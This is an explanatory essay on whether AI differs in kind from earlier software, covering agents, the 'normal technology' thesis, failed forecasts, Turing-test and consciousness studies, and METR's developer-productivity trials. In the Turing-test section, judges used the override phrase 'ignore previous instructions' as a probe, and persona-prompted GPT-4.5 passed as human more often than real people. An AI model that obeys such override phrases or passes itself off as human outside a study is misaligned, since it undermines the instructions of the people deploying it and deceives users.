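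The reader who offered the chemistry comparison also raised a harder case, the monstrous spreadsheet, which is unusual software that people debug differently from a conventional program. The reader suggested that AI might be like that, only more so. Manheim, who had worked with such spreadsheets in finance, answered that they need no new concepts. He says programming did need them when it separated from circuit design, such as finite state machines, which describe a program as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and the formal logic behind databases. He claims that deep learning requires a similar rethinking.

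This is a better test than a definition because it concerns what people need to know to do the work. Manheim points out that some people who can't code write effective prompts for language models, and that others study the mathematics of neural networks without coding. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because statisticians were fitting models long before language models existed, and many people in software companies have never written a program. The cooker company would also need both kinds of knowledge, since it has to use conventional code to store complaints, protect customers' data and send messages.

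Another commenter drew the line by whether people already understood how to do the task being automated. People understood the simple motion a lawnmower automates and the arithmetic a calculator automates. Deep learning automates something people do all the time without understanding how, which is to generalise from many examples. The commenter was not sure that this historical progression was real, but the distinction does not depend on it. The distinction also puts the break at machine learning generally, well before ChatGPT.

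### One system for open-ended tasks

Language models have a stronger claim to being new because one system can attempt a wide range of tasks. Karpathy based "Software 3.0" on this in a talk published by Y Combinator, *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), where he called language models a new kind of computer that people program in English. *Karpathy on Software 3.0 and LLMs as “people spirits”* contrasts this with Software 2.0, whose networks sort things in a fixed way. The cooker company's classifier is Software 2.0, and its one-sentence instruction to a language model is a small Software 3.0 program.

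Karpathy later told the Sequoia Capital audience that he thinks this flexibility comes from training on the internet, which contains examples of a huge number of tasks. A model that learns to predict that text has to learn many of those tasks at once. The user's text then selects what the model does, much as a program selects what a conventional computer does.

Karpathy's favourite illustration is MenuGen, an app he built because he often did not recognise the dishes on restaurant menus. The app read a photograph of the menu, generated a picture of each dish and displayed the result as a new menu. Then he saw someone give the photograph to Google's Gemini and ask it to add pictures of the dishes. Gemini returned the same photograph with the pictures added. Karpathy concluded that his app "shouldn't exist". He also described having models turn a pile of documents into an organised reference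 work, which he thinks no conventional program could have done.

The essayist in The New Atlantis had stressed the same generality, arguing that no simple adjustment would let Tesla's driving system manage air traffic or pass a medical school entrance exam. *Why Does AI Feel So Different?* (2025), an essay first published on the blog of the software company nilenso, describes this generality in daily life. Its author moved from Bangalore to Toronto and used AI to choose cough medicine, understand the school system and fix a dryer.

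Computers were general-purpose machines long before language models. The same laptop can do accounts and play films, but someone had to write a separate program for each job. With a language model, a plain request can take the place of that program. Many people did not expect this to come from machine learning. One participant in the discussion of Manheim's essay had assumed that programming languages would grow steadily closer to English until computers could translate sentences into formal logic by rules that people understood. Researchers largely gave up on writing such rules and trained models on examples instead.

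Generality is still uneven, as the car wash example shows, and a model will often attempt a task it cannot do. But ELIZA, the word list and the classifier could not have attempted the manager's question about the fitter. Of the differences discussed so far, generality best separates language models from earlier learned systems.

### Who determines the next step

An agent extends this from single answers to whole procedures. Suppose the cooker company lets a language model search its order records, consult a list of product recalls and draft emails. After reading about the smell, the model might look up the fitter's visit, check whether the cooker has a known fault and draft a warning to the customer. For a different complaint, it might use other tools in another order. The developer supplies the tools and permissions, but the model's output determines which tool runs next, whereas in a conventional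 program the developer lays out each branch in advance.

Karpathy gave Sequoia Capital the example of installing software. Companies usually distribute an installation script, which becomes very complicated when it has to work on many kinds of computer. For Claude Code, he said, the user can instead paste a block of text into an agent, which inspects the machine, carries out the installation and deals with errors as they appear. But two installations may follow different steps, which makes a failure harder to reproduce.

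Chess programs and route planners have long chosen their steps while running, but their programmers defined the possible moves and the measure of success. An agent can receive its goal in ordinary language and write a new command if no existing one fits. How much control the developer gives up is adjustable. For example, a company can require a person to approve every email or let the agent send them without approval.

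Baldur Bjarnason, in *The Elegiac Hindsight of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the impression of novelty by looking at how people use AI products. He was writing about the assistants that followed ChatGPT, which left the choices to people. He says a person uses such a product like any other software, and it does things for them as other software does, except in an AI way. He also expects fluent text to make people trust the results too much, as ELIZA's users did. This is a fair description of someone asking a chatbot to shorten a letter, and a reason not to conclude that a machine is new in kind because it offers a new kind of conversation. It fits an agent less well when the user states a goal and leaves for an hour. Even then, it concerns how people use the product, not how the product produces its behaviour.

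### Software that writes software

The nilenso essay *Why Does AI Feel So Different?* calls AI a "recursive paradigm shifting paradigm shift", meaning that AI and software can now use and build each other. A conventional program can call a language model, as an autocomplete feature does, and a language model can run conventional programs and write new ones. The essay also holds that AI *is* software, so it rejects Manheim's original slogan while agreeing with most of what he wanted to convey. Karpathy likewise kept the word "software" and gave it a new version number, so the argument for a difference in kind does not depend on what AI is called.

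In August 2025 the essay's author thought AI still lacked the autonomy to build complete, meaningful software. In June 2026, Karpathy wrote that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap", in a comment on Claude Fable 5 quoted by Willison (2026). Karpathy's examples were dashboards, single-use apps and much larger sets of tests. AI could already write programs in August 2025, but over those ten months the programs became larger and more dependable.

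Programs have produced other programs since the 1950s, when the first compilers translated human-readable code into machine instructions. But a compiler needs a complete and precise program to start from. A language model can start from a vague request and fill in what the user left out, which makes it useful but also introduces mistakes. When an agent built MenuGen's payment system, it matched purchases to accounts by email address, so a customer who paid using a different address would not have received the credits. Karpathy had to specify that every user needed a permanent identifier, which seemed so obvious to him that he found the mistake "weird".

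The nilenso essay goes further and suggests that sufficiently advanced AI could build itself, though its author says this was not yet happening without humans. The suggestion is a forecast about capability, so it does not support the claim that existing models are a different kind of thing.

### When each difference began

Most of the claimed differences have some precedent, but language models changed their scope.

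| Claimed difference | Earlier form | What language models added |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour learned from data | Credit scores and spam filters | Learning from general text, without labelled examples of each task |
| No line of code to correct | Large neural networks of many kinds | Many unrelated abilities that depend on the same weights |
| One system for open-ended tasks | Computers that needed a separate program for each job | New tasks on request, in ordinary language |
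| Steps chosen while running | Chess programs and route planners | Goals in ordinary language and a far wider choice of actions |
| Software that writes software | Compilers working from complete instructions | Programs written from incomplete requests |

The top two rows separate machine learning from handwritten code, so they cannot explain why the systems of 2026 seem unlike those of 2016. The other rows are stronger evidence for a difference in kind that began with language models, but the evidence better supports a new combination of generality and plain-language control than a property with no precedent.

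Trained models can be a new kind of thing even if their capability rose gradually. GPT-3 could already attempt new tasks from a few examples in 2020, though often badly, and a model can be new in kind for years before it is reliable enough for most work. Karpathy, for example, said in June 2025 that a new kind of computer had arrived, and told Patel four months later that agents were still about a decade from doing an employee's job.

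## Comparison with earlier technologies and earlier waves of excitement

A technology can be new in kind and still change society at a familiar pace. An electric motor works on a different principle from a steam engine, yet factories took decades to get much benefit from electricity. People who call AI a large but ordinary change mostly mean that its pace will be ordinary, and they often add that earlier claims of a break proved wrong.

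### General-purpose technologies

Economists call a technology general-purpose when its effects spread through the whole economy. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, contrasts steam power with better bread ovens, which help only bakers. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who gave the idea its standard form in 1995, set three conditions: many industries must be able to use the technology, it must keep improving, and it must prompt its users to invent things of their own. The last condition explains why some inventions raise growth for so long. The productivity gain from light bulbs levelled off once nearly every building had them. The dynamo, which generates electric current, led to new machines, products and ways of organising factories, and these created further uses for electricity.

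Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, scored language models against these conditions in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker needed for a task without lowering the quality. They judged that a model alone could do this for about 15% of tasks in the American economy, and that a model with additional software built on it could do it for 47–56%. The breadth of the affected tasks is evidence for the first condition, and the gap between the two figures is evidence for the third, because much of the benefit depended on inventions around the model. But the raters were judging what was possible, partly with software that nobody had written yet, and it takes years to see whether users actually invent such things.

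If AI meets the conditions, it belongs with technologies as important as steam and electricity. It could still differ from them in kind, since steam and electricity themselves have little in common as machines. Its progress could also include a jump, since AI Impacts found large jumps even in familiar technologies such as aircraft.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build a fuller argument on this history. They call AI "normal", as they do electricity and the internet, meaning that it is a tool people can and should control, not something like a separate species. The word does not mean mundane or predictable, as they stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They offer this view as a description of current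 AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They predict that economic and social transformation will take decades, which they call their median outcome, without attaching a probability to it.

The prediction depends on distinguishing between the invention of new methods, the development of products, and their adoption. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, creating a better language model is invention, using it to power a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers is diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan adds a later stage in which people adapt what they do to the technology. His coding example goes from language models to AI code editors, then to individuals making simple apps, and finally to extremely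 personalised software.

Each stage has its own limits on speed. Companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulators, and a better model does little to speed this up. The pair's main precedent is factory electrification. Electric motors date from the 1880s. According to a summary also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, factories did not become much more productive until the 1920s, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around electric power.

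Radiology is a more recent case. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction. A hospital's hiring also depends on how many scans its doctors order, but the case illustrates how a machine can take over part of a job without reducing the number of people who do it.

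In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that gradual effects do not show that AI belongs with past technologies. This is logically right, because hospitals and law firms would take time to reorganise around any invention, even an unprecedented one. Slow adoption is therefore mainly evidence about institutions. Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology, makes a narrower claim that fits this evidence. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a conference of historians that people were adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable", which could be true even if the technology itself were unprecedented.

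The word "normal" also bothers people who dislike the industry's claims. Watters (2026) rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, and the writer in Prospect was "deeply sympathetic" to the thesis but uneasy about its name.

### The thesis in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor had to answer several challenges during 2026. In May the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), asked whether AI was a normal technology. He accepted their view of the economy so far, since American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. He disagreed with them about danger, because AI can develop abilities that its developers do not foresee.

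Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in their newsletter that their argument about misuse had never depended on slow adoption. An attacker does not have to reorganise a company before causing harm. On misuse, they argue instead that society can strengthen its defences without extraordinary government restrictions. Their historical argument therefore applies much better to jobs and growth than to cyberattacks.

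The same month, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google had not released the code, defined what counted as human help, or checked whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems online. The critics still accepted that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

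In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a leading machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) added the condition that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Even then, he argued, no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

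Narayanan applied this in September to Anthropic's chart of how much of its own AI development it had automated. Some readers took the chart as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Narayanan answered that handing over a task is not the same as automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He cited software engineering as a precedent. A year earlier, many people had expected output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams had since roughly reached that point, but they released software only moderately faster, the benefit to users was unclear, and companies still needed engineers. He expects people to remain necessary for the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential.

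The software example supports both Narayanan's thesis about the economy and the programmers' reports from the previous winter. Teams now delegate nearly all their coding to AI, which Karpathy thought unworkable for his own project in October 2025, but the people who use their software have not seen a comparable improvement. Both observations fit the idea that AI crossed a threshold in one occupation while its effects spread slowly beyond it. A sharp rise in an entire industry's output within a year of a new model's release would be stronger evidence against the thesis. Narayanan makes an exception for recursive self-improvement, so his framework does not rule out a future break.

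### Speech recognition, always a few years away

In *The AI Illusion*, Roberto Pieraccini (2026), who worked on speech technology in the 1990s, recalls that researchers were wrong about the field's future for decades. He and many of his colleagues predicted every year that people would be talking naturally with computers within a few years. Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates was perhaps the most persistent forecaster. In 2005 Matthew Paul Thomas collected the predictions Gates had made since 1997 about when speech recognition would become mainstream, and the predicted dates were 2007, 2002, 2008, 2003, 2010 and 2015.

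Such expectations led investors to fund companies and companies to launch products. Pieraccini says that meeting them took nearly thirty more years and "a completely different technology". The forecasters were right about the direction but wrong about the date and the method. Pieraccini is somewhat embarrassed by the period because he was one of the people making the promises.

The history of AI contains many failed predictions. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted general-purpose superhuman intelligence within a decade. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a 2025 history column in Communications of the ACM, describes disappointment as the main theme of AI's twentieth century, when methods that impressed people on small laboratory problems failed on real ones. *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology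 and Democracy, lists three failed forecasts for 2025. Elon Musk expected chatbots to become smarter than humans, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected fully autonomous AI workers, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of all code by the end of the year.

These misses differed in size. Amodei's forecast was wrong for software as a whole, but by September 2026 Narayanan, who is skeptical of such forecasts, was describing many teams whose code came almost entirely from AI. For those teams the forecast was months late, while Gates's earliest date was off by many years.

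Gates was forecasting what computers would do, whereas programmers in the winter of 2025–26 were describing work they had already handed to agents. A record of failed forecasts is a good reason to distrust the next forecast, but a weaker reason to distrust a report of finished work. ELIZA's users show, however, that such reports can also mislead.

Pieraccini calls language models one of the most remarkable achievements in the history of computing, but he thinks five illusions have grown up around them, which he names autonomy, science, knowledge, craft and the market. In his view, these illusions make the technology look more finished, scientific, autonomous and economically settled than it is.

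He examined autonomy by testing the popular idea that a team of specialised agents can do more than a single agent. The agents had to plan a trip by searching for flights and hotels within a budget and a set of dates. With equal computing power, a single agent did as well as the teams, which cost more, took longer and had more points of failure. He also found that a few lines of ordinary code did some of the agents' jobs better, such as checking whether a date fell within a range. He accepts practical reasons for dividing work, such as preventing an agent that reads customer records from also issuing refunds. His experiment covers only one kind of task, and its result is evidence against elaborate teams rather than against the model.

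Other veterans make a similar distinction. Jerry Kaplan took his doctorate in AI in 1979 and co-founded Teknowledge, one of the first companies to sell expert systems, the rule-based programs behind the 1980s boom. Interviewed in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he called the idea that AI will rise up against humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". But he also called the technology very powerful. He compared chatbots to a dog that can bark but not bite, and said agents are different.

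### The AI effect

People also make the opposite mistake of no longer regarding something as AI once a computer can do it reliably. Computer scientists call this the AI effect. Larry Tesler, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, put it as "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook defined AI in nearly the same way, as the study of how to make computers do things that, for the moment, people do better.

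The effect distorts the history of AI. If people stop calling systems AI once they work, that history consists largely of failures, and the newest system looks like the first that ever worked. Someone who remembers that spam filtering and route planning were once research problems will see longer and steadier progress.

Sometimes, though, people have a good reason to decide that a solved problem didn't require general intelligence. Many had assumed that playing chess well did, but programs mastered the game with techniques that were of little use for anything else. The decision should depend on whether the ability transfers to other tasks. Language models' abilities transfer far better than chess programs' did, so the chess precedent is a poor reason to discount them.

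In *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, the political scientist David Karpf (2026) recalls an old saying that people call what computers can already do "machine learning" and what they cannot yet do "artificial intelligence". He thinks this habit has recently reversed. Around 2011, he notes, journalists called nearly every breakthrough machine learning. Since about 2022, they have called everything AI, from routine statistics to systems that do not exist.

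The column in Communications of the ACM treats it as odd that researchers who had called their work deep learning took up the old name "artificial intelligence", since the industry usually invents new names for old ideas. It attributes the choice to films and novels, which had made the term familiar to everyone. Relabelling alone can change how people see a technology. A spam filter from 2015 came to be called "AI" in the 2020s even if nobody had altered it.

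### "AI" as a marketing label

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, writing that AI "is a marketing term" and does not refer to a coherent set of technologies (quoted by the podcast Voices of VR). They think people use the term when they stand to profit from the belief that a product resembles a human or can do things that require human judgement. Bender repeated in a June 2026 encyclopedia entry that the term refers to no coherent set of technologies, and added that none of the products sold as AI live up to the claims made for them.

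Karpf's example of the confusion is an October 2025 New York Times essay by A. J. Jacobs, who had tried to live for 48 hours without AI. Jacobs found it almost impossible, because algorithms help run the electricity grid, the water supply, grocery deliveries and his email. He concluded that he would have to collect rainwater and forage for food. Karpf replies that Jacobs got this result because he counted nearly everything a computer does as AI. If he had given up only generative AI, such as ChatGPT and Claude, the two days would have been easy.

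Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that even protests against "AI" as a single thing reinforce the industry's hype. The machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that he had warned against the term "AI" in 2019 because it would obviously cause hysteria. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, describes President Trump's proposal to the United Nations in September 2026 to use a grander name, "super intelligence", for the most advanced systems.

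These critics have a strong case against sweeping statements about AI, but a much weaker one against claims about a specific system. An algorithm that balances a power grid and an agent that writes software have so little in common that "AI has changed everything" is nearly impossible to test. "Language models that run as coding agents became far more useful in late 2025" refers to particular products with release dates, and it could be true or false whatever those products were called. Bender and Hanna also argue that some tasks intrinsically require human judgement, but that is a separate claim, and the history of the word cannot establish it.

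Karpf accepts the narrower claim. He does not write code, but people he considers smart and well-intentioned find the coding tools very useful, and he no longer thinks that worth disputing. He calls the change in programming "interesting, but bounded", and writes that it is a watershed for people who enjoy building side projects. An agent recently emailed him offering to cut a clip from his podcast for $20, and he expects a flood of such messages.

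### What sceptics have to concede

The philosopher Dan Williams shares much of this scepticism but thinks it has limits. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) examines what he calls the superintelligence perspective. Its supporters expect AI to automate AI research within a few years, then surpass the best humans at almost every mental task, and transform the world soon afterwards. Williams doubts this, partly because they are predicting the fastest transformation in human history, and such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

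He argues, however, that a responsible sceptic has to accept how quickly AI is improving. Such a sceptic can no longer dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete, deny that they can do things they demonstrably do, confidently predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce. He thinks that none of the remaining objections is decisive, and that at most they show the enthusiasts are wrong about the speed and scale of change, but not its direction.

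Williams supports this with past forecasts. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems achieved one in July 2025. By contrast, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI's development up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. These are two selected cases, and Musk's and Altman's missed predictions count against the argument. But sceptics have also made the kind of error Williams warns against. The 2025 column in Communications of the ACM suggested that producing text one word at a time made new ideas unlikely, but within about a year language models were helping to prove famous conjectures.

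His concession is about the future, so someone can believe that a break has already happened without sharing the superintelligence perspective. They could accept that language models differ in kind from earlier software and that coding agents crossed a threshold in 2025, and still think the economy will need decades to absorb them.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much weight the false alarms deserve:

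*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true*

Suppose that one in ten past announcements of a break in AI proved right, so that a new one starts with a 10% probability of being right. Evidence that is three times as likely if the break is real as if it is not raises that probability to 25%, so the sceptic is still more likely to be right. Evidence that is 36 times as likely would instead raise it to 80%. Past false alarms affect only the starting probability, which depends on what is counted as an announcement. A list of dated forecasts gives a worse record than a list of systems that people were already using for paid work.

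Speech recognition shows the risk of judging a technology only by its record of failed predictions. For decades, people who doubted each claim that it was "a few years away" were right, and each failure made them more confident. Unless they tried the technology themselves, they would have kept doubting it after it worked.

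## Experiments on how far impressions of AI can be trusted

People who try a system themselves can still misjudge it. Some have believed that a program had a mind when it plainly had none, and others have thought that a tool saved them time when it slowed them down. Researchers have measured both mistakes, though mostly with systems that are now outdated.

### ELIZA and its users

ELIZA could only apply fixed rules to what users typed, but its best-known script hid how little the program knew by imitating a psychotherapist. If a therapist responds to a story about a boat trip with "tell me about boats", people wouldn't usually assume the therapist knows nothing about boats.

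Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, tried the program and after a few exchanges asked him to leave the room. The tendency to attribute human qualities to such a program became known as the ELIZA effect. Her reaction suggests that knowing what the program is offers little protection, but one case cannot show how common the effect is. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), a paper on machine consciousness, argues that modern chatbots magnify the conditions that made such reactions possible.

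### A blind comparison

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) put ELIZA and three language models through the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and both try to convince the judge that they are human. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably pick out the person.

The researchers recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Judges saw the two conversations side by side for up to five minutes, then said which partner was human, how sure they were and why. Participants also served as the human partners. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

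Some models received only minimal instructions, which told them to convince the judge that they were human and gave them background such as recent news. Others also received a persona, which told them to write like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the system for the human.

| System | Instructions | Students | Online participants | All |
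|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A judge guessing at random would identify the machine as the human half the time. When GPT-4.5 used the persona, judges in both groups did so significantly more often, which means they chose the model more often than the real person.

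ELIZA's score is a rough measure of the ELIZA effect among people who were on their guard. In 23% of games, judges decided that ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, was the human. One of them explained that the actual human had seemed too hostile to be a real person. Some of these wins probably reflect guessing, however. ELIZA would have won just as often if judges had guessed in 46% of the games and answered correctly in the rest.

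This controlled comparison can separate a change in the system from a change in the observer. The researchers assigned the opponents at random, and the judges did not know which system they faced, so shifting expectations cannot explain why they chose GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human about three times as often as ELIZA.

The gap is a poor measure of capability, though. GPT-4o could write programs and answer exam questions, but with minimal instructions it did no better than ELIZA. GPT-4.5 with minimal instructions scored higher than ELIZA, but not by a statistically significant margin in either group. Adding the persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing its weights.

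The judges rarely tested intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited the witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation, and some said they could "just tell". Judges were more often right when they said something bizarre or ordered the witness to ignore its previous instructions. They were also more often right when they based their verdict on what the witness didn't know, since knowing too much can reveal that a witness is a model. People who often used chatbots or knew more about language models were not consistently better judges.

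Other versions of the test have given different results. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) followed Turing's own instructions more closely, using GPT-4, and only one participant misidentified the model. The paper concluded that claims of a pass were premature. GPT-4 is older than GPT-4.5, so the model, the procedure or both may explain the disagreement.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model has since passed in Finnish, which has much less training data than English. But the paper stresses that results are "not properties of models alone", and it mentions a test among rock climbers in which a model knew the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about the bodily side of climbing. How human a model seems therefore depends partly on who is asking and what they know.

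### Who thinks ChatGPT is conscious

Unlike judges in a Turing test, who look for a hidden machine, ChatGPT users know they are talking to one. Psychologist Clara Colombatto and neuroscientist Steve Fleming asked 300 American adults whether ChatGPT had conscious experiences such as feelings. The sample roughly matched the US population in age and gender. McKenzie (2024), in *Tool or conscious entity?*, reports that 67% of respondents attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT.

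The survey used a scale from 1 to 100, and the 67% includes everyone who chose a number above 1. Some of them thought ChatGPT was as conscious as a human, while others just didn't rule consciousness out. Saying that two-thirds of Americans think ChatGPT is conscious would therefore overstate the result.

The more often people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it. Colombatto told McKenzie that the researchers had expected the opposite, because frequent users might come to see it as a tool. She did not know whether regular conversation makes a system seem conscious or whether people who already think it conscious are keener to talk to it.

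In a larger Polish survey, *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, a similar share of respondents (74% of 1,736) attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. Older and more educated people were slightly more sceptical, and right-leaning people slightly less so. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed thousands of people from more than 70 countries and found that 36.3% had at some point felt that an AI truly understood their emotions, or had had a similar impression.

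People's answers in such surveys may express a considered belief, a passing feeling or a figure of speech. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that someone can say a chatbot is conscious without believing it, or imply it by saying that the chatbot "cares". People say comparable things about cars and printers.

*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which a chatbot's reflections on its own thinking and its expressions of emotion did more to make it seem conscious than its apparent knowledge did. A chatbot that says it might have misunderstood may therefore seem more conscious than one that solves a harder problem without comment. The same cue could also raise one respondent's rating and lower another's.

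*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* proposes an experiment that would vary a system's apparent signs of a mind independently of how the system works. If people's ratings of whether it has a mind followed the signs alone, researchers would learn how people judge minds but little about the machine. Developers can already change many of these signs by adjusting how a model talks.

The mistake is plain in ELIZA's case because anyone can read the program's rules. No accepted test for consciousness exists, so the surveys about ChatGPT show only that many people disagree with most experts. They also do not show that attributions of consciousness rose when the models improved. The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, listed changes in the same people over time as a topic for future research.

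Believing that a machine has a mind is also different from believing that it is competent. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, distinguish attributing experience, such as emotions, from attributing intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. The programmers who reported a break in late 2025 were mostly describing competence, so an error about consciousness is only weak evidence that they misjudged it.

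### Developers who felt faster

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested programmers' impressions more directly. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code is public. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. They earned $150 an hour for taking part.

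The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing errors and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use it. If they could, they were free to choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. The researchers calculated the effect as

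*change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1*

and adjusted it for the forecast difficulty of the tasks, because those with AI happened to be slightly harder.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside economists and machine-learning specialists predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38%, even though the researchers paid them more for accurate forecasts.

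The programmers were reasonably good at judging time in other ways. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 is perfect, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. The trial also relied on their own records of the hours they spent on each task. Their mistake was in judging how AI affected their speed. Nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so a programmer who feels faster is comparing the time a task took with a guess at how long it would have taken without AI.

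Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting, checking the results and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Some found the work less tiring, which might make a long task feel shorter, but Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this explanation unclear.

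The researchers examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects extremely well, and worked on large and complicated code. The AI was unreliable and lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors had. Several of these causes would matter much less to someone starting a small program from scratch, as many of the following winter's enthusiasts were.

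The size of the slowdown is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, and 16 people doing one kind of work cannot represent all programmers. The gap between belief and measurement is better established, because any slowdown in that interval would contradict the 20% time saving the participants reported.

People can also underestimate the benefit. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Freelancers who used Copilot finished a short, standardised task 56% faster, but guessed that it had made them about 35% faster. Becker and colleagues note that the task, writing a very basic web server, was unlike most software work and probably resembled much of the model's training data. The two trials are evidence that programmers are bad at estimating the effect of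 AI, but they don't always exaggerate it.

A constant tendency to overrate AI would not explain the testimony from late 2025, because programmers would then have been as enthusiastic in October as in January. Karpathy found agents unhelpful on his own project in October and changed his mind within three months. Bias could explain such reversals only if it grew over the winter, perhaps as programmers heard one another's stories, and nobody measured whether it did. Many of the reports were also about whether an agent could finish a job at all, which a programmer can check by running the result.

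### The trial that became harder to run

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published results from more than 800 tasks on 24 February 2026. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own establishes that AI made people faster.

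The original group was 19% slower with AI, so the change among the returning programmers suggests the tools may have improved. But the ten who came back may have differed from the six who did not, and they had more time to learn the tools. METR reported averages for the whole trial, so its results don't show whether any improvement came with the November models.

The bigger problem was that programmers increasingly refused to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

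When programmers withhold the tasks that AI helps with most, a trial misses the largest gains. Suppose AI saves no time on half of a programmer's tasks and cuts the time spent on the other half by 90%. If the programmer submits only tasks from the first half, the trial will find no benefit. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds, although withholding seems not to have affected most programmers or most tasks.

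The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have discouraged some people from taking part. Measuring how long tasks took had also become harder, since programmers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

METR concluded from conversations with participants that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

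The refusals are some evidence, because turning down paid work costs more than giving an enthusiastic survey answer. They show that people strongly preferred to work with AI, but not that they worked faster with it. Many programmers in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down.

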